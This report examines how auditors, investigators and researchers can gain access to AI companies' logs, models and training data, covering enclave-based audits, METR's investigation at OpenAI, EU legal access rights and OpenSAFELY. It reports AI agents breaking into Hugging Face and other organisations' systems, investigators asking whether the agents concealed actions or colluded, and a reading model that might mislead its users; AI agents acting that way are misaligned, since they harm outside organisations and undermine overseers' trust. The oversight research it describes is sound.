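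Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that systems that issue such certificates guarantee only that a program does what it was written to do. If the agreed program allows subtraction, running it inside an enclave will not stop it from exposing the island teacher.

They also distinguish between the source of data and its accuracy. An enclave can prove that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, it could prove to the news publishers suing OpenAI that their search had run unchanged on a particular file of conversations, but not that the file contained every conversation it should. The certificate would still be valid if OpenAI had removed a million conversations beforehand.

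### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working example at the University of Cambridge that tests AI models rather than logs. An auditor often wants to keep its test questions secret so that the company can't train the model to pass, and the company wants to keep its model secret. Both upload their material, encrypted, to an enclave, which runs the test and produces a single overall result. It then publishes a certificate containing that result and the hashes of the model and the test.

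The company can also run the tested model for users in another enclave, which won't start if the model's hash differs from the one in the certificate. Each answer then comes with proof that the tested model produced it. This would stop a company from submitting a cautious model for the test and selling a different one.

The team tried the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising, and responses to toxic prompts. They then repeated the tests on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

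| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it had to use an ordinary processor. It was only about 10 per cent slower than a similar processor without an enclave, but cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. Accuracy was lower mainly because the team used a compressed model to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system on GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

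These prices would not rule out using enclaves for logs. Suppose a reviewer wanted a model in an enclave to write a 50-token summary of each of 250,000 conversations, the number in each of Anthropic's 2026 pilot studies. At the prototype's rates, writing the summaries would cost $725 and take one machine about 79 days, compared with $15 and 17 hours on the GPU. Reading the conversations would add to the cost and time. A simple word search would be much cheaper because it needs no language model.

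In 2023 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without copying it, used enclaves to evaluate AI. Schnabl and colleagues mention this earlier work but say the system lacked generality and reproducibility.

### Trusting the hardware

An enclave requires people to trust the maker of the hardware instead of its operator. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon was both, since it designed the enclaves and owned the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which certificate to believe. But every copy of the audit would contain the model and the test questions, so an attacker could obtain both by breaking into any one copy.

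Researchers have repeatedly found ways into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack, published between 2021 and 2025. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. In an active attack, a malicious operator interferes with the enclave while it is running. In a memory aliasing attack, the attacker makes two addresses lead to the same memory, then reaches protected data through the address that the processor does not guard.

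An attestation certificate identifies the low-level software as well as the program, so once someone discovers a fault, reviewers can refuse to use the affected version. This does not help people whose data went through the enclave before the discovery.

How much an attack matters also depends on who owns the machine. If an AI company ran a reviewer's program on its own log in its own building, it would already have the log, but by breaking into the enclave it might be able to read the reviewer's secret search terms or forge a certificate for a result the program never produced. It would also have unlimited time alone with the hardware. A reviewer who suspects the company of hiding something should therefore ask for the enclave to run in a data centre the company does not control.

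## Auditors and incident investigators inside AI companies

Secure enclaves have rarely been used in real audits. OpenMined has tried them with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in live use, according to Brundage and colleagues. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators could do little more than send a model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few, mostly government institutes, had tried deeper access to internal documents or to a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The contracts were usually confidential, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

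METR got more access in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their chains of thought and review unpublished evidence about the risks from AI agents inside the companies. According to METR, each company could veto publication of its own evidence but had no editorial control over the report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says this access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

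### What each level of audit would open

Brundage and colleagues propose two main ways to give auditors access to sensitive material. The company can issue them secure, monitored devices or have them work on its premises under controlled conditions. For the most sensitive records, it might allow only part of the audit team on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or use an AI system to summarise documents that no outsider may read.

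This resembles the locked rooms in the copyright cases, but auditors would also interview staff, and an independent mediator would settle disputes about access. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop the company from watching or influencing the auditors' tests. That is hard to do if auditors work on monitored devices, because the company can see what they are looking for.

How much the auditors see depends on which of four "AI Assurance Levels" the audit is meant to reach. Each level adds to the access given at the level below it.

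| Level | Duration | Logs and internal records | Training data | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | A few internal documents about one system, and written statements by the company | None, only the company's statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, decisions and past incidents | Subsets | $1 million or more |
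| 3. High | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, internal messages about safety, and any other system or decision | Yes | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Logs across all infrastructure that reveal tampering, plus unannounced inspections | Yes | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they can catch sloppy work or a company that reports only its best test results, but they still assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. Level 3 should expose most concealment, and level 4 is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the two higher levels would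 not be feasible before 2027.

The logs named in these descriptions mostly record how a company trained and tested its models. Usage logs are not named at any level. An auditor who wanted to see how safeguards work in real conversations would therefore have to negotiate for usage logs at level 2, although the level 3 power to examine any system should cover them.

The cost estimates are very rough. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and those organisations would gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

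### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine records of what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms of access.

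The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, and the researchers started work at OpenAI that evening. They had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, after they had raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They could investigate seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in use inside the company?
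2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main events, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the question about the test's design. The others resemble questions that METR had already published as a guide to such investigations. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI investigated the incident.

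OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded related events during training, which went back to May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

### The records OpenAI supplied

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used a particular shared file store. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought. OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the file store, which contained the agents' messages to each other.

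The researchers had both transcripts and messages, so they could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the set covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

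Any reviewer who receives two records of the same events could copy this clever check, but it has limits. Even if all 100 messages had matched, about 3 per cent of the total could easily have come from agents whose transcripts were missing. The check also could not cover messages that agents had sent by other routes. OpenAI estimated that the file store held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the same software. METR found this estimate plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

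The researchers could not use the main model, which had powered about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the model to see what it would do in slightly different circumstances. The researchers did question nine OpenAI staff in some depth.

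Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for three people to read. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR warns that the model made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and that it might have deliberately misled the researchers.

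OpenAI therefore supplied both the evidence and the software that read most of it. That software, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under investigation, since it had powered the other 5 per cent of the agents. Sending the transcripts to a rival company's model would have raised confidentiality problems, but the researchers might have been able to run an open model on OpenAI's own machines and compare its answers with GPT-5.6 Sol's on a sample of transcripts.

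### The right to redact

METR could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the chains of thought. OpenAI limited METR to 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

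As a safeguard, METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers still can't see what was redacted, but METR has told them whether it matters to the conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. METR admits that it considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the episode is a good reason to want investigators whose access does not depend on the company.

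### A good precedent or a restrictive one?

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. It accepted no payment apart from the credits, and it praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked. METR's report also gave the public information that OpenAI's own report left out. OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages, compared with METR's 91, and gave only a hypothetical example of an agent's message (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), while METR's report quotes real messages.

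On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter in the thread *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations, with a law requiring it if companies refuse. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the same restrictions as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority auditors should have.

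METR's praise and the criticism mostly concern different things. OpenAI was generous with records relevant to the agreed questions, but it had a say in those questions and chose the dates. It could also censor the report, whereas a crash investigator can publish without the airline's permission.

The privacy risks were probably much lower than in the New York Times case, because the transcripts recorded AI agents taking a test rather than people asking for advice. The redactions METR explains mainly protected OpenAI's intellectual property. If an incident involved customers' conversations, handing over 1,300 unmasked transcripts would be much harder to justify.

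Control over what outside evaluators publish is likely to remain disputed. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of both companies said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside them, and that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for this. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

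### What METR says a full investigation would need

METR had set out a much more ambitious kind of investigation in a July blog post, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Independent researchers would lead the investigation, or at least review it in depth, and try to find out both what the agents did and why they misbehaved.

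| What METR asks for | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
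| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The searches would use a model to sort training records and count how often similar incidents had happened during training. For a more thorough investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether it behaves differently. This would be better evidence of a cause than finding suspicious records, but retraining can be very expensive. METR accepts that a narrower investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, as happened in August.

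### Can an auditor make do with less access?

Companies resist opening their models. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could manage with other resources instead. They varied access to the model's internal workings, computing power, and "data", by which they mean the number of queries an auditor can make to a model. They did not vary access to usage logs or training corpora, although they suggest that later studies could.

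For each task, the team trained a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one closest to the answer. The team measured computing power by the size of the probe and ran every combination 64 times.

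| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | More access |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer |

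The group comparison is a kind of fairness audit. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, the gap is 0.10. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while extra access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

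In the second task, a dishonest developer took the auditor's query but reported the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the model's scores and all its hidden layers raised a probe's score by about 0.19 on average.

Auditing without access was almost certain to fail, because these models answer only yes or no, and a "yes" looks the same whichever query produced it. Swapped answers would be easier to notice in a chatbot, since an auditor who asked about ibuprofen might get a reply about ferries. The result is therefore weak evidence about auditing chatbots.

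The lie detection task is closer to real audits. Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which language models either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. Giving a probe the hidden layer closest to the answer improved its score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored slightly higher, at 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to its score.

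Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and on one kind the probes did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lies, perhaps because they fit the training examples too closely. Auditors seldom know what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

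Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another. Their results support this for fairness audits and, to some extent, for familiar lies, where 0.90 may be good enough for some purposes. They note that three tasks can't represent all audits. Their contour charts also plot the best of the 64 runs, and an auditor with one attempt could not count on matching that result.

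For some questions, one kind of access cannot replace another. OpenAI gave the METR team plenty of transcripts and computing power, but no number of old transcripts could show for certain what the main model would have done under different conditions.

### The 31 December deadline

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, each must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish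 their work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleged a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues had already suggested a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

The commitments Stan lists do not specify which records the auditors will see. Unless the accord's full terms or the companies' contracts require more, a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to test one model through its API for three weeks. That could count as a level 1 audit, and the auditor would not need to see any usage logs or training data.

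## Rights of access in European law

The White House accord lets each company and its auditor decide what the auditor will see. Two European laws take part of that decision away from the company. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates large online platforms, gives approved researchers a right to data that platforms do not publish. The AI Act gives public authorities access to some training data and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, examine general-purpose AI models.

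### ChatGPT as a search engine

Researchers can use the DSA only for services that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot among them.

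The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a September lecture in which Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS explained that ChatGPT can now search the web and that the DSA has no category for AI services.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT its designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million users counts only people who use the search function, and that many chats involve no search. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but left out private messages. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat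 function may be one. A researcher therefore has a fairly strong case for access to conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, but should expect requests for any others to be contested.

OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

### One application from start to finish

Suppose the university team that wanted 50,000 conversations mentioning a medicine applies for them in January 2027. To be safe, it asks only for ChatGPT conversations that included a web search. Its application would follow Article 40 of the DSA and the procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025).

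The team applies through an online portal. Applicants must work for a university or another research organisation, which need not be in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the other conditions. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and request only what they need. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge, and the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or measures against them. These risks include harm to public health, so a study of dangerous dosage advice should qualify.

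Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its European base makes the decision. OpenAI's base is in Dublin, so the team needs approval from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The team can apply through its own country's coordinator, but that office gives only a preliminary opinion. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons.

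The regulator would probably ask why the team needs 50,000 conversations when 5,000 might be enough, and why it can't use the chats that people have already donated to researchers. The team could answer that donors may not be typical users. Since chats contain personal data, the team would also need a legal basis under data protection law and evidence that it had assessed the risks to users.

If the regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request", which obliges the company to provide the data by a set date. The regulator can let OpenAI send the data to the team, or require everyone to use a secure processing environment run by OpenAI or another organisation, much as the planned European Health Data Space will do for medical records. OpenAI has to publish its own suggestions for how to provide access, which the regulator must consider but need not follow.

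The operator of a secure environment must document that it guards against unauthorised copying, gives each researcher a separate login, records what they do and supplies enough computing power. If OpenAI were the operator, it could see from those records which conversations interested the researchers, so the team would be wise to ask for a different one.

Some of the rules would have helped the reviewers in the copyright cases. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data, which need not be exhaustive, and supply codebooks explaining the data they hand over. They also can't restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research, unless the regulator's request specifies such restrictions.

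OpenAI would have 15 days to ask for changes, on either of two grounds: that it does not have access to the data, or that providing the data would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It would also have to propose an alternative. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial concerns can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. User privacy is not a separate ground, because the regulator should already have dealt with it, but OpenAI might argue that private chats are confidential information.

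The regulator then has another 15 days to decide, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article, *Art. 40 DSA*. If OpenAI disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and the researchers can take part only if the regulator invites them. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, but the parties can go to court at any stage. A platform that thinks the researchers should get no data at all may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law as soon as the request arrives, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, reprinted by Mondaq.

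| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, with extensions |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the total of these limits at 175 working days, so the team might not see a conversation until about September 2027. An extension or a court case would make the wait longer.

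Even then, OpenAI would extract the conversations itself. The regulation contains no specific procedure for checking that the company has included every conversation that matches the request.

### What happened to the first applications

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of its three members had taken part in a pilot for the new system. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions.

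Some of the faults were easy to avoid. The team failed to prove its status partly because it had sent documents in a language other than English or Irish. The regulator also wanted more information about the team's independence and security, the amount and period of the data, and what the team would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had written something like a grant application, but they needed a legal case prepared with their universities' lawyers and security staff. This advice is useful, but easier to follow at universities whose lawyers have time to help.

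They also note that even if an application succeeded, nobody outside the team could see the data, so other researchers would struggle to check the findings.

According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), national coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features.

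Accounts differ on whether any applications had succeeded by September. Weller said in her lecture on 16 September that regulators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data. But Vermeulen and Lemoine had written on 4 September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was "already using" such access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. They may have meant an application still under review. Either way, very few researchers, if any, had received data almost a year after the portal opened.

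Researchers can get public data more easily by applying directly to the platform, but approval rates vary widely between platforms. Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three-quarters. This route will be of little use for studying ChatGPT because most conversations are private.

While the rules were being drafted, platforms objected that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would be careless with it. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data. She also complained that the platforms' catalogues are superficial, so applicants have to guess what data exists.

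The two sides also disagree about what counts as data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms have taken advantage of the lack of a legal definition to treat data as aggregated, anonymised sets prepared in advance. If OpenAI took that view, it might offer the medicine team monthly counts of questions about each drug. These counts would reveal very little about any user, but they would not show the team whether ChatGPT's answers were dangerous.

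### What authorities can inspect under the AI Act

The AI Act's powers of access belong to public authorities. Article 74 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. When its work requires it, the national authority can have full access, including remotely, to the data the developer used to train, adjust and test the system. It could check, for example, whether the training data contained hardly any successful applicants over 50. Under Article 21, it can also request the system's automatic logs if the developer controls them.

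These powers do not cover most chatbot conversations, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. They may also apply to few systems for some time. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices.

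General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate articles. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can use an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

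Training data appears in Article 74 but not in Article 92. The Commission could still ask for some of it as "additional information" under Article 91, but a developer might dispute that the Commission needs it. The same is true of usage logs. The Commission's powers to test a general-purpose model are therefore clearer than its powers to read the model's training data and usage logs.

### A public summary or an inspection?

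Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, which anyone can read without special access. Developers must use a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers must name the large public data sets they used and the programs, called crawlers, that collected web pages for them. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

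| Question | Public summary | Inspection of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company train on its users' chats? | Yes, the company has to say | Only if the reviewer can recognise them |
| Did it license data from other companies? | Yes, in general terms | Seldom, because the text does not show the contract |
| Which crawlers did it use, and when? | Yes | Only if the records include these details |
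| Is a particular novel in the data? | Usually not | Yes, if a search can find it |
| Does the data contain a private person's name? | No | Yes, if a search can find it |

Suppose a developer collected pages from a million domains. Its summary would list 100,000 of them and would probably leave out the travel blog that mentions Morag. A newspaper that didn't find its domain in the summary could not be sure that its articles were absent from the training data, because the developer might have copied them from other sites.

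The summary reveals almost no one's personal information, but the company writes it. An inspector can check it against the training data, for instance by searching for chats that the company says it never used.

California's AB2013 also requires a public summary, with different contents. Developers must say whether their data sets include personal information or copyrighted material, which would at least warn Morag that the data may include people like her. They must describe the sources or owners of the data sets but need not list the largest websites. Unlike the EU's AI Act, AB2013 doesn't empower officials to inspect the data, so they would have to rely on other laws to check whether a summary was true.

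### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first known use of these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic came after incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Questions about monitoring could involve usage logs, although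 a company could also answer them by describing its monitoring.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers quickly questioned whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company had planned to test its agents on other people's systems. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

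On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg, formal investigations could open that month or in January. The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Commission has so far relied on what the two companies chose to say in their answers. It can fine them for misleading answers, but only if it discovers that they are misleading. When METR's researchers visited OpenAI, they could check transcripts and agents' messages against each other. The Commission could try to obtain the same records under Article 91, but whether OpenAI has to hand them over may depend on the dispute over the research exemption.

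## Health records: bringing researchers' code to the data

If the Irish regulator approved the university team's request for ChatGPT conversations about a medicine, the team might have to read them in a secure environment. Medical researchers in England already use OpenSAFELY, a system that runs their programs on patients' records from general practitioners (GPs) without letting them read the records, and returns only tables and graphs. A team at the University of Oxford built it during the COVID-19 pandemic. By contrast, UK Biobank, a charity with health data on half a million volunteers, let researchers download copies for twelve years.

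### From dummy data to a finished table

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people who take lithium have missed their kidney tests. (The drug can damage the kidneys, so doctors should check them regularly.) According to OpenSAFELY, her project would go roughly like this:

1. She obtains ethical approval, and then approval from NHS England, the public body responsible for the service.
2. She lists the codes that GPs' software uses for lithium prescriptions and kidney tests. The lists are public, so a doctor can point out a missing code.
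3. She writes her program on dummy data, a table of invented patients with the same columns as the real one.
4. When the program works, OpenSAFELY sends it to the data centre where a GP software company already stores the records. It runs there automatically, and a public website logs the run.
5. She views the resulting tables inside the secure environment, checks them for anything that could identify a patient, and asks to take them out.
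6. Two trained checkers, who can't see the patient records either, examine each file. They can approve it, ask for changes or reject it, and she gets it only if both approve.

OpenSAFELY removes names, addresses and dates of birth from the records but does not rely on that for privacy. Its staff point out that anyone who could search the records freely could easily use public facts to find a celebrity's medical history.

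The last step matters even though the researcher sees only totals. Her table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Age | Missed the test | Version for release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 46 | 45 |
| 40 to 64 | 81 | 80 |
| 65 to 79 | 38 | 40 |
| 80 and over | 2 | Withheld |
| Total | 167 | 165 |

If she withheld only the 2, someone could work it out by subtracting the other numbers from the total, so she also rounds those numbers to the nearest five and calculates the total from the rounded numbers. UK Biobank (2026) gives its researchers similar advice. OpenSAFELY's checkers deal with most requests in under seven days.

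The researcher's code becomes public when she publishes her results. If she abandons the project, the code should still become public within 12 months of running on real records. Anyone could then discover that a program had searched for one woman on one island, but only by reading the code.

This arrangement protects patients very well, but it can hide problems from the researcher. If a hospital did some of the kidney tests and the results never reached the GP, her program would count those patients as having missed the tests. Someone reading real records might notice hospital letters about the tests, but she would see no sign of them in the dummy data.

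### How many patients, and how long a wait?

OpenSAFELY covers more than 58 million patients, according to the project page of the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that leads it. Two companies, TPP and Optum, store the patients' records. As of January 2026, OpenSAFELY had temporarily closed the records stored by Optum to researchers because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. Studies that used only TPP's records have typically covered about 24 million people, so the 58 million figure overstates how many patients' records researchers could use at that time.

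By spring 2026, OpenSAFELY (2026) had supported more than 200 projects at about 30 organisations, with over 100 published outputs. The best known, a study published in *Nature* in 2020, linked the records of 17 million adults to 10,926 deaths related to COVID-19. Men's risk of such a death was about 1.6 times that of women, and Black and South Asian people's risk was nearly 1.5 times that of white people, even after adjustment for age, deprivation and existing illnesses. The University of Oxford (2026) credits the platform with shaping shielding policy, which advised the most vulnerable people to stay at home. Oxford is assessing its own work, but the study does show that researchers can answer an urgent and detailed question without opening anyone's record.

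Until 2026, OpenSAFELY was only for research related to COVID-19. NHS England accepted the first applications on other subjects from 23 February to 30 April and promised decisions by 31 May, so applicants could expect to wait between one and three months. Some decisions may have taken longer, since minutes from NHS England (2026) show an advisory group still discussing OpenSAFELY applications in July and August. The promised wait is still much shorter than the 175 working days that a disputed request under the Digital Services Act could take. The Bennett Institute (2026) put the charge at £25,000 per project.

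### The gap in UK Biobank's platform

UK Biobank's volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010 and agreed that approved researchers anywhere in the world could use their data for health research. From 2012, researchers could download copies of the data with names removed. Their institutions signed contracts to keep the copies secure and delete them at the end of each project. More than 4,000 projects received data this way.

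In 2021 the charity opened a cloud platform to all its researchers, because whole genomes took up too much space to send out. In 2024 it made the platform the normal way to access all its data and blocked downloads of its own files. Researchers still had to download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. Someone could open the data, change it slightly, save it under a new name and download it.

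UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes and meets the "safe outputs" requirement by reviewing researchers' publications. This might catch a table that reveals too much in a journal article, but it can't stop someone from taking a spreadsheet of participants' data off the platform. In March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank*, a briefing from medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, described the platform as "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank already knew that it needed such checks. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until the checks were in place.

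### Participants' data on GitHub and on a shopping site

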